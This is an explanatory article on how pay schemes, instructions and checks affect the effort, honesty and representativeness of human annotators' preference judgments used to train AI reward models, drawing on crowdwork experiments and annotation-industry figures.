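# How incentives shape the quality of human feedback used to train and oversee AI

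## Who supplies the human feedback that trains AI, and what do they get for it?

Human feedback consists of people's judgments about an AI model's behaviour: which of two answers is better, how an answer rates on a scale, what needs correcting, what breaks a rule. Developers use these judgments, collectively called *oversight data*, to train and check models. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main method, that developers rely on people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people find it much easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

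Many of the people who supply feedback to train AI are contractors paid by the hour. Others are volunteers, users who press a thumbs-up button in passing, or office workers whose employers record their screens. Their different reasons for taking part affect how carefully they read, whether they report what they really think, and how closely they resemble the people the model will serve.

### From one choice to a changed model

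Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep the deposit because of a scuffed floor. The chatbot writes two answers. Answer A explains that ordinary wear usually doesn't count as damage and ends by asking where she lives. Answer B is longer and more confident but relies on a rule from another country. An *annotator*, a person paid to make this kind of judgment, reads both and picks A.

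That pick is a *preference judgment*. It means only that the person thinks A is better than B, not that A is correct. Lambert points out that the comparison can be useful even when both answers are wrong. Some developers also ask how much better A is, on a scale of five or eight points, though they commonly reduce the rating to a win and a loss before training on it.

The judgment then goes into a *reward model*. To build one, a developer takes a language model and alters it so that it reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a single number, a score. The scores have to fit the choices people made, and the link between the two is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

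P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The chance that someone prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% when A leads by two, and 98% when A leads by four. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself.

Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair of responses, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores response A two points above response B and the annotator picks A, the penalty is about 0.13 and the scores barely change. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is about 2.13 and the effect on the scores is about seven times as strong. Choices that the model rated as unlikely therefore affect it most, whether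 they reflect insight or a misclick.

The annotator plays no part in the next step. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The annotator's judgment about a scuffed floor therefore has a very small influence on answers to questions she never saw. The developer then usually collects more judgments on the updated model's answers, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection.

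The formula is a convenient simplification that people's preferences don't fit exactly. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during labelling and depend on context and framing. On complicated questions, a person may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

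### The suppliers and their terms

Professional annotators generate the preference data for the most popular language models, and developers mostly reach them through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that recruit coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists to work on projects for OpenAI, Meta and others. Annotators receive money for their work, and the contract determines who owns it.

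The best survey of these workers comes from Scale AI, which has an interest in the results. *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), with figures produced by the consultancy Oxford Economics, surveyed 914 Americans working on Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Some 94% said that extra income drew them to the work, and 91% named flexibility. About 70% also said they were passionate about the AI industry, though some may have said so because a company in that industry was asking. The work was a sideline for most, with 54% working under 20 hours a week and only 9% working 40 or more.

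Domain experts are the fastest-growing group in that workforce. Lawyers and doctors may compare answers as generalists do, but often they write problems that a model can't yet solve, or marking schemes for those problems.

Ordinary users supply judgments as a by-product of using AI products. ChatGPT has shown people two replies and asked which they prefer, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and learns from the one the user selects. Users get the service, free or at the normal price, but get nothing extra for their judgments. Lambert adds that companies vary in whether they train on these clicks or only use them to compare models.

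Volunteers come closest to being rewarded with influence. On Arena, a public website, visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. In return, they get free use of the models and a very small influence on a ranking that developers watch closely.

Employees are another source of feedback. Scale AI describes recording people as they debug code or switch between applications, so that AI agents can learn how to plan such work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that models lack knowledge of how a task gets done and how a particular company does it, and that the company's staff have the second kind. Employees earn a wage for their job, and the employer decides whether to pay them extra for the recording.

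All of these people have less control over the feedback than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators apply the labels, but a project manager or the client often decides which values those labels should favour.

### What the work pays

On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which gathers listings from dozens of platforms, listed 4,968 open roles. The median advertised rate was $50 an hour and the typical range was $35 to $150, though a Vietnamese voice job offered $11. Pay varied widely by type of work. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* gave a median of $60 for coding, and its *AI Video Evaluator* gave a median of $14 for robotics data, which includes tasks such as judging videos.

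The platform matters almost as much. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which compares median rates for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically offered US residents 4.35 times what the worst-paying one did. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. Across all countries, the gaps in single fields looked like this:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
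|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of that spread is geography, since platforms hire in different countries, and some is probably seniority.

These are offers, not earnings. The median weights every listing equally, regardless of how many people it hires or for how long. Half of the robotics listings disappear within about a week. The site can also earn commission when a reader signs up through its links. It tracks platforms with public job boards, so it may miss labelling work that local outsourcing firms fill by other means, including some of the labour described in AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

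Unpaid hours lower the real rate further. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, criticizes unpaid training and time spent waiting for work. Someone paid $50 an hour who spends ten unpaid hours waiting and training for every twenty paid hours makes about $33 an hour. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* put the average for US trainers at $31 an hour in early 2026, well below the job-board median. But that is a vendor's estimate for a different mix of jobs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to unpaid time.

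The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $133 each, or less than three hours' pay at the job-board median. Mercor also advertises a network of more than five million experts, so fewer than one in a hundred of them is paid on a given day.

### How much human judgment developers still buy

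Models now do much of the grading. A developer can ask one model to pick the better of two answers from another, and teams that can't afford annotators often do. In mathematics, a program can do the grading instead, marking the right answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. The leading developers don't disclose how they divide the work between people and machines, and Lambert calls the balance in the latest models unknown.

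Scale AI estimates that worldwide revenue from data annotation was between $8.2 billion and $15.1 billion in 2024. This includes labelling for driverless cars and medical scans, so feedback on language models accounts for only part of it.

In July 2026 The Information reported on a Mercor financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes that report in Chinese. It puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that build foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue went to contractors. By November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice the figure of a year before, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that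 the company is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

The best-funded buyers, who have the strongest AI graders, still spend heavily on people, but they now buy more than judgments. Mercor also sells tests, marking schemes and simulated workplaces, so its revenue can't be converted into a number of comparisons. Foody maintains that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He has an obvious interest in that being true, but sales so far support his claim. Even so, Mercor hedged in 2026 by buying Deeptune, a maker of practice environments where agents learn by attempting tasks. Some researchers expect such environments to replace human feedback in some areas.

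### Effort, honesty and representativeness

Whoever supplies it, feedback can be good or bad in three separate ways.

*Effort* is the care a person takes over judgments. Formal models represent it as η (the Greek letter eta), the fraction of items an annotator judges carefully, and assume she clicks at random on the rest. Suppose careful readers prefer answer A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap of two points in reward score. If η is one half, A wins only 69% of the recorded comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.8. Random clicking shrinks the gap but leaves A ahead. A consistent shortcut does more damage. An annotator who saves time by always choosing the longer answer teaches the model to be long-winded, and collecting more of her judgments won't cancel the error.

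*Honesty* means reporting a judgment that the annotator reached herself and actually holds. She can read every word and still be dishonest if she chooses the answer she expects her reviewer to approve. Submitting a chatbot's judgment instead of her own is also dishonest, even when the chatbot is right. If the client asks which answer better follows its guidelines, an honest annotator reports which one she thinks does, whether or not she agrees with the guidelines.

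*Representativeness* is how closely the judgments match those of the people the model is meant to serve. It can only be assessed across a whole collection of judgments. In the Outlier survey, 84% of annotators had at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. This is an advantage when they judge chemistry, but less so when they judge what sounds condescending.

Feedback can easily have some of the three qualities (effort, honesty and representativeness) without the others. Imagine that the company behind the tenants' chatbot hires forty housing lawyers at $141 an hour. They read everything and report exactly what they think, so effort and honesty are both high. But they also like answers with citations and careful exceptions, while the tenants wanted to know what to write to the landlord by Friday. Training on the lawyers' choices would therefore produce a chatbot suited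 to lawyers. If the company replaced them with a representative sample of tenants who skim the answers, the feedback would be honest and representative, but the tenants would put very little effort into it.

### The buyer who cannot see effort

Of the three qualities, effort has the oldest economic theory. A developer wants annotators to read carefully but receives only their clicks, and a click after two minutes of thought produces the same record as a click after two seconds. Those two minutes tire the annotator and take time from other work, while the developer gets nearly all the benefit. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. The buyer pays for effort it cannot observe, so the supplier, who has to make the effort, has a reason to provide less of it. The term comes from insurance, where a person with full cover has less reason to lock the door.

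Annotators are usually paid by the hour or by the item, and neither method ensures that they read carefully. A higher rate may or may not make them more careful. The developer can time each task, but an annotator can leave a page open without reading it.

Checking this work is harder than in most trades, since a preference judgment often has no correct answer to compare it with. The developer can check whether two annotators agree, but careful people disagree too. If two careful readers pick the same answer three times in four, they will match on about fifteen of twenty shared items, while someone tossing a coin will match a careful reader on about ten. Chance alone will push some careful readers down to twelve and some coin-tossers up to thirteen.

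Developers who buy through a data company can't see how much effort the company puts into supervising its annotators either. A small contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week, and Lambert expects the buyer to reject a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones for poor quality. He also says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

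## Does higher pay produce more careful judgments?

Higher pay makes people more careful at some tasks and has no effect at others. It helps when more care can improve the answer and the annotator expects care to change what she earns. Flat pay often doesn't meet the second condition. An annotator who gets $50 an hour whether or not she finishes reading the answers she compares has no obvious reason to finish them if the rate rises to $80.

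Most of the experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Researchers had workers find typos, label photographs or transcribe speech because those tasks can be marked right or wrong. The workers didn't compare chatbot answers, so applying the results to preference judgments takes some guesswork.

### What each form of pay rewards

A developer can pay annotators per comparison, per hour or per fault they flag, and can add a bonus for accuracy. Each arrangement rewards a different kind of bad work. Pay per comparison tempts annotators to click before they have read both answers. Hourly pay removes the rush but rewards dawdling. Pay per fault rewards them for flagging things that are fine. An accuracy bonus rewards matching an answer key, which is useful if the key is right but otherwise teaches annotators to guess what the checker wants.

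*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared the first three forms directly. The researchers used a task from Planet Hunters, where volunteers look at graphs of a star's brightness and draw boxes around dips that might mean a planet is passing in front of the star. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew the right answers. They paid Mechanical Turk workers per graph, for their time, or per box, and the pay never depended on accuracy.

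Mao and colleagues compared paying workers per graph, per box drawn and for their time, and needed a safeguard against abuse of each scheme. Workers had to spend at least five seconds on each graph, so that those paid per graph couldn't click straight through. They could draw at most eight boxes on a graph, so that those paid per box couldn't cover it with boxes. Sessions ended after three minutes of inactivity, so that those paid for time couldn't keep earning without working. Even with these safeguards, the three schemes cost about the same but produced significantly different accuracy and took workers different amounts of time. The researchers conclude that a buyer with a fixed budget can use the form of pay to trade accuracy against speed.

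Money wasn't the workers' only concern. Many said they had stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work.

Piece rates can work very well when bad work is easy to notice. When the American windscreen company Safelite switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, it became 44% more productive, according to a study by Edward Lazear that Mao and colleagues cite. But Safelite also had a policy that discouraged rushed jobs, and customers notice a badly fitted windscreen. Careless preference judgments are harder to detect because they look just like careful ones.

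### Why a raise sometimes works

The best-known finding is that higher pay produces more work but not better work. In 2009, Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers a fixed sum per task, such as putting images in order or finding words in a jumble of letters, and let them continue for as long as they liked. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), better-paid workers did more tasks but did them no better. Yin and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a worker paid a fixed sum per task gains more by starting the next task than by improving the current one. Mason and Watts also found that workers who were paid more thought the task deserved more. The workers seem to have treated whatever they were offered as roughly the going rate, so the better-paid ones didn't feel well paid.

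In the same research, the form of pay did affect effort. Workers put in more effort when Mason and Watts paid them only after a whole bundle of tasks than when the researchers paid them for each task.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result for flat pay. They offered 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 typos. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did. Others learned that they would get it only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both groups found 1.3 more typos on average than workers who were offered no bonus. Total pay averaged 97 cents per worker with the conditional bonus and $1.50 with the unconditional one.

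Ho and colleagues suggest that an unconditional dollar makes Mechanical Turk workers more careful because their pay is never quite guaranteed. A buyer can reject the work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers her approval rating, so she has to guess how good is good enough. To test this explanation, the researchers told some workers that they would be paid if they found even one typo, and put the first typo near the top of the article. With that guarantee, workers on the basic rate found 1.5 fewer typos, and workers with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer. Much of the extra care apparently came from fear of rejection.

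Ho and colleagues turn this into a formula. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives her the highest value of

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay and b is the bonus. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about her chances of receiving each payment if she does work of quality q, and c(q) is the time and tedium of doing work of that quality.

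Suppose an annotator is paid 50 cents for each batch of comparisons the company accepts. She thinks it will accept a skimmed batch 90% of the time and a careful one 98% of the time, so care raises her expected pay by eight percentage points of 50 cents, or 4 cents. If she would need at least 8 cents to make the extra effort worthwhile, she skims. At $1.50 a batch, care adds 12 cents, so she reads properly. But if she believes the company accepts every batch, care adds nothing to her expected pay at any flat rate.

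The same reasoning applies to hourly work, where the risk is being dropped from the project. An annotator earning $50 an hour has more to lose than one earning $15, but that makes her more careful only if the company drops people for careless work. If it mostly drops people for being slow, a raise gives her a stronger reason to hurry.

Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from higher pay because the tasks were easy enough for people to do well on low pay, or because the instructions had already shaped workers' ideas of what work would be accepted. Either reason may explain the conflict with Mason and Watts.

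The size and terms of a bonus also matter. In further proofreading tests, a 5-cent bonus did little or nothing. Across bonuses from zero to a dollar, an extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more typos, with most of the gain toward the lower end of that range. Workers improved by similar amounts whether earning the bonus required finding 25% or 75% of the typos others found. They showed no clear improvement when it required 100%, perhaps because some thought they couldn't earn the bonus and stopped trying.

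If quality rises with pay at first and then levels off, that would explain why Yin and colleagues found the same quality with bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents. Their base pay was one cent per task, so even the smallest bonus was four times the base, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison. Pay can also be too high. In *Crowd IQ*, Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues (2012) gave Mechanical Turk workers a standard IQ questionnaire and found that performance didn't rise steadily with payment.

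### When more effort can't help

Ho and colleagues tested a one-dollar bonus for accuracy on four kinds of task. They also checked whether, among workers without a bonus, those who took longer did better.

| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes, by 0.42 typos per extra minute | 1.3 more typos found out of 20 |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per extra minute | More correct pairs than under any flat rate |
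| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No clear link | None clear (95% accurate without it) |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No clear link | None clear (75% accurate without it) |

The handwriting was mostly easy to read, so there was little to improve. The speech was hard, and workers got a quarter of the words wrong, but listening longer didn't help someone who couldn't make out the accent. The bonus improved quality only on the tasks where workers who took longer did better work. Only four tasks were tested, and slower workers may differ from faster ones in other ways, but the pattern is plausible.

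More effort probably improves some preference judgments but not others. In the tenant's case, answer B relied on a rule from another country. An annotator who looks up the rule will discover this, so paying her to be careful could improve her choice. If both answers are accurate and she has to say which one sounds less condescending, another five minutes won't help much.

Ho and colleagues recommend a small pilot at flat pay, in which the buyer plots the time people take against the quality of their work. If the two are unrelated, a bonus is probably a waste of money. This is good advice for tasks like finding typos, but many preference judgments have no agreed measure of quality. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* makes the same objection to using this research in social science, because the studies in which pay improved work all had objective criteria for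 judging it. Without an answer key, a company can tie bonuses to monitoring or to how well people anticipate each other's answers. The second method worked best among the schemes that Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*.

Research on more complicated judgments doesn't fill the gap, partly because researchers say little about what they pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. The researchers in those studies most often set pay by rule of thumb, without giving a reason.

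### Clear rules against vague standards

Annotators can also make mistakes because they don't know what the developer wants. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested how much clearer instructions help and compared that gain with the gain from a bonus.

In one study, 307 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, looked at the same 100 photographs of building entrances and marked each entrance as barrier-free for a wheelchair user or not. One group received a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Another received detailed rules: no steps, no doorstep above two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. The third group's rules left out the height limit and the handrail. Within each group, about half could also earn a £3 bonus, worth two-thirds of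 the base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

Annotators with the full rules got 85.6% right, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the vague standard. The bonus raised accuracy by only about two percentage points across the groups, and its effect was statistically clear only among people who had the full rules. Those with both the full rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7%. The bonus also slowed people down, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds per photograph, but the extra time improved accuracy only slightly, because looking longer doesn't help people apply a rule they haven't been given, such as the one about handrails.

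The bonus was also a fairly imprecise reward for accuracy. It required at least eight correct answers out of the ten checked, so someone who is right 75% of the time would still collect it about 53% of the time, compared with about 85% for someone who is right 86% of the time. Checking more answers would have separated them better.

The comparison between instructions has a serious problem because the researchers graded answers against the full rules, which only one group had seen. If a photograph showed a gentle ramp with no handrail, an annotator following the vague standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage it, and the researchers would mark her wrong. Laux and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that people with the rules still made mistakes, that differing interpretations aren't welcome in accessibility, and that the rules came from German building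 codes. These are fair points, but the 11-point gain still mixes better judgment with closer agreement with the researchers. The small gap between the incomplete rules and the vague standard suggests that much of the gain came from knowing the missing details.

If a developer wants annotators to apply a policy consistently, the experiment is good evidence for spelling out the policy before paying bonuses. Laux and colleagues judged rules the cheaper way to raise accuracy, although they left out the cost of writing them. But detailed rules could do harm if the developer wants to know which answer tenants prefer. Annotators would agree more often, but only because they were all applying the developer's idea of a good answer.

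### Does payment drive out interest?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying on money is itself the problem, because payment displaces *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake. Their position paper, *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, is also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*.

Santy and colleagues describe a person who starts out interested in a task and then begins to earn money from it. She sees herself working for pay and concludes that pay is why she does it. She also feels that the work is no longer really her choice. As her interest fades, the platform offers more money and tightens its checks, which leaves even less to enjoy. Eventually she looks for shortcuts, such as getting a chatbot to do the task. Santy and colleagues contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people write a great deal without pay.

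In a classic 1973 experiment, preschool children who already liked drawing and drew for a promised reward later spent less of their free time drawing than other children did, and their pictures were slightly worse. Ho and colleagues describe a result closer to paid work, in which students answering 50 IQ questions did worse with a very small bonus than with none, but better with a larger bonus than with none. The lesson could just as well be to pay adequately.

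Payment can displace annotators' interest in the work only if they have that interest. Nearly all the annotators in Scale AI's survey said they came for the extra income, though most also said they were passionate about the AI industry. According to Laux and colleagues, reviews of the psychological research agree that money improves performance on dull work but disagree about its effect on interesting work. If displacement happens in annotation, it is more likely among experts inventing hard problems than among people comparing hundreds of similar pairs of answers.

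Santy and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they cite some of the evidence inaccurately. They list Mason and Watts among studies supporting the idea that higher pay leads to better contributions, but Mason and Watts found that higher pay increased the amount of work people did without improving its quality.

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) is a better test of how meaning affects paid labelling. The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India to click on the centres of cells in medical images. They told one group that the cells were tumours and that the work would help cancer researchers. They gave a second group no explanation and called the cells "objects of interest". They also gave a third group no explanation, and warned them that nobody would keep their labels. Every worker earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the next,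 and so on down to 2.

Telling people about the cancer research led them to label more images. In that group, 80.6% labelled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of the group given no explanation, and 45.6% labelled five or more, compared with 37.1%. The information made no clear difference to accuracy. People who expected their labels to be thrown away were less accurate. The share of cells they marked within two pixels of the centre was about seven percentage points lower than in the group given no explanation.

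Chandler and Kapelner suggest that the drop occurred because workers had no incentive to be careful if nobody was going to check their labels. The workers whose labels were to be discarded didn't rate the task as less meaningful afterwards. The result fits the formula about pay and rejection at least as well as it fits the theory that people are less careful when their work seems pointless.

The experiment shows that a sense of purpose can attract people to paid work and keep them at it for longer. It can't show that pay drives purpose out, because the pay was also the same in all three groups. That would take paid and unpaid groups doing the same meaningful job. Mao and colleagues came closest to this in their study of people searching for planets, though they compared existing volunteers with new paid workers and didn't assign people at random. With a suitable form of pay, the paid workers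 were about as accurate as the volunteers and possibly faster, which suggests that payment didn't spoil the work.

Developers would also find it hard to get as much unpaid work as they need. Volunteers help with projects about planets and galaxies, but in their own time. Developers need judgments in repeated rounds, and thousands of volunteers seem unlikely to compare answers about insurance forms on a schedule. Santy and colleagues favour games as a source of data, citing the ESP Game of 2004, whose players labelled millions of images for fun. But the game didn't last, and they know of none that has supplied machine-learning data over a long period. They also accept that enjoyment appeals to some groups more than others. Pay has a similar problem, since the rate affects who takes part.

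None of this is a reason not to tell annotators what their work is for. Explaining it costs almost nothing, and a company can do it while paying them.

### Conditions on commercial platforms

The experiments lasted minutes, while commercial annotators may work on a project for weeks under terms that can change. The complaints about unpaid hours in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draw on a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity. Data vendors stress flexibility, but an arrangement that lets annotators leave at any time may also let a platform change their pay rate. Vendors want to attract workers and customers, and unions want to improve conditions, so both have a stake in how the work is portrayed. A survey of annotators can show what they dislike, but not whether their labels got worse.

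The best experimental evidence is against sudden pay cuts. Yin and colleagues gave each worker two tasks in a row, with a bonus for each. In one version, workers had to find five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no effect when it was the same for both tasks. But when the bonus fell from 32 cents to 4, scores on the second task dropped by 0.62 points out of five, relative to workers offered 4 cents both times. When it rose from 4 cents to 32, scores improved by only 0.30 points relative to the same group.

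These were drastic reductions. Lowering the bonus from 16 cents to 4 also reduced quality, but lowering it from 8 to 4 had no clear effect, so the experiment doesn't show that cutting an hourly rate by a fifth would make annotators careless. Yin and colleagues also excluded workers who couldn't say afterwards whether the bonus had changed, which left 1,000 of the 1,270 people recruited for the picture task. The effect across all recruits was probably smaller. But an annotator who relies on the income may react much more strongly to a cut than someone who loses only the chance of a 28-cent bonus.

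The effect of unclear scoring may depend on what annotators don't know. They make more mistakes when they don't know what counts as a right answer, as the wheelchair experiment showed, but they may work harder when they don't know how many right answers they need. Ho and colleagues offered some proofreaders a bonus for finding five typos and others a bonus for finding 25% of those that other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were practically the same, but workers with the vaguer one found 1.9 more. Keeping the pass mark secret for weeks could still damage honesty, even if effort stayed high, because annotators who lose marks without learning why could easily start guessing what the reviewer likes. That is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

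Time limits are also a plausible but unproven cause of bad work. If a careful comparison takes four minutes and the timer allows two, annotators can't do it carefully, whatever the bonus. The link between time and accuracy in proofreading suggests that a tight limit would make proofreading less accurate, while the speech results suggest that it might not matter much for transcription. To test the effect on comparisons, a developer could randomly assign annotators different limits for the same comparisons and check their choices against those of experts who had no limit.

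Unpaid training can put people off. Chandler and Kapelner required all workers to watch a three-minute video and pass a quiz before earning anything, and about a quarter left without completing a single image. Some of them might have left anyway, since there was no group with paid training for comparison. The effect on data quality is less clear. Chandler and Kapelner presumed that the people who dropped out of the discarded-labels group would have done much worse work than those who stayed. If so, unpaid training could raise average accuracy, but it could also screen out good annotators who can't afford to work for nothing.

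## How can a company pay for care when a judgment has no right answer?

When preference judgments have no answer key, a company can tie an annotator's pay to a measure that rises with care, such as how often she agrees with an expert or with her own earlier choices. It can also compare her answers with those of other annotators, which requires a different theory.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically how many judgments a company has to check to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, and how it should set pay based on the results.

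### What guessing does to a reward model

Effort in Liu and colleagues' model is again η, the share of items an annotator judges carefully. If a share p of careful people prefer answer A, and the other judgments are coin tosses, then A wins a share

q = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Suppose 80% of careful people prefer A, and annotators judge 60% of their items carefully and choose at random on the rest. In 100 comparisons, A wins 48 of the 60 careful judgments and about 20 of the 40 random ones, for a total of about 68. A reward model fitted to an 80% win rate would score A 1.39 points higher than the alternative. A model fitted to 68% scores it only 0.75 points higher, and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

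Guessing shrinks big differences more than small ones. If 99% of careful people prefer A, the true gap is 4.60 points, but at the same level of effort the reward model learns a gap of 1.35. As a result, an answer that nearly everyone prefers looks only modestly better than one that four in five prefer.

A company that knew η could correct for guessing by calculating p = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)/η. But it would need almost four times as many comparisons as it would with careful annotators to estimate p equally precisely, so guessing would still be expensive. Estimating η is also hard. Developers can learn little about any one annotator from the quality of the finished model, because they pool her judgments with many other people's and often with AI-generated data.

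### Agreement with an expert

The usual check is to have an expert judge a sample of the annotator's items and count how often the two agree, but careful people disagree too. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which trained in-house annotators and annotators hired from the general public compared the same 209 pairs of responses and either named a winner or called the pair equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so in most of the mismatches one group saw a tie and the other didn't.

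In the model, the chance that an annotator agrees with the expert on an item is

(1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

and pₑ is the chance that the expert picks A. The number c measures how much agreement reveals about care. It is close to 1 when nearly everyone picks the same answer, and close to 0 when either careful people or experts are evenly split.

If the expert always picks A on the pair where 80% of careful people prefer A, c is 0.6. On items like this, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 80% of the time, and one who is careful on four items in five agrees 74% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 530 checked items, with a 5% risk of failing the always-careful annotator and a 5% risk of passing the other.

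Liu and colleagues also calculated the lowest error that any test of this kind could achieve on four public preference datasets, even if the company knew p for every pair. On three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), a reasonably reliable assessment takes between 100 and 500 items. The fourth, from Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

If an annotator does 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them for each weekly review. A company that could afford this could have experts do the annotation instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

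The datasets supplied only estimates of p. These came from human ratings for HelpSteer, GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback, and reward models for the other two. Nobody recorded how carefully any annotator worked, so the figures show how much checking a company would need if real annotators behaved like those in the model.

### Asking the same question twice

A *self-consistency check* does without the expert. The company shows the annotator some items a second time and counts how often she makes the same choice. If she is guessing, she will match herself half the time. If she is careful, she will match herself with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) allows for honest changes of mind. Her overall chance of a match is

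(1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

This is the formula for the expert check with 1 − δ in place of c. Liu and colleagues prove that self-consistency gives a more accurate estimate of effort than the expert check when 1 − δ is greater than the average value of c, meaning that careful people agree with themselves more reliably than they agree with the expert.

In their main simulations, Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.02. At that value, an annotator who is always careful gives the same answer to a repeated item 99% of the time, and one who is careful on four items in five does so 89% of the time. Sixty repeated items are enough to tell the two apart. If the company passes anyone with two mismatches or fewer, it will fail about 2% of the careful annotators and pass about 4% of the less careful ones. The expert check needed roughly nine times as many items and had slightly higher error rates.

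Liu and colleagues found that self-consistency checks had the biggest advantage over expert checks on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety comparisons with many near-even splits. Their simulated self-consistency check made fewer errors there than the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes.

This all depends on δ, which Liu and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They tried values up to 0.2 in some simulations, but the true value may be much higher. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared chatbot responses to their own past questions. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 judgments without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had originally called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

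Participants could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches probably came from people who switched to a tie. Some participants may also have been careless. But if careful people who had to pick a winner also matched their own earlier answers only 68% of the time, δ would be 0.64, and telling the two annotators apart would take about 1,900 repeated items instead of 60.

A company that doesn't know δ can't tell from the match rate how careful an annotator is. An annotator who matches herself 68% of the time could be a careful person with changeable preferences (δ = 0.64), or a person with steady preferences (δ = 0.02) who is careful on only 37% of items. The company would have to estimate δ separately, perhaps by repeating items with people it already knows to be careful.

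How well self-consistency measures care depends on what an 80% preference for A means. If 80% of people firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B, each careful annotator will repeat her own choice, and self-consistency is an excellent check. If each person is torn and picks A four times out of five, a careful annotator will match her own earlier choice only 68% of the time. She would match an equally torn expert just as often, so repeating items would have no advantage over comparing her answers with an expert's.

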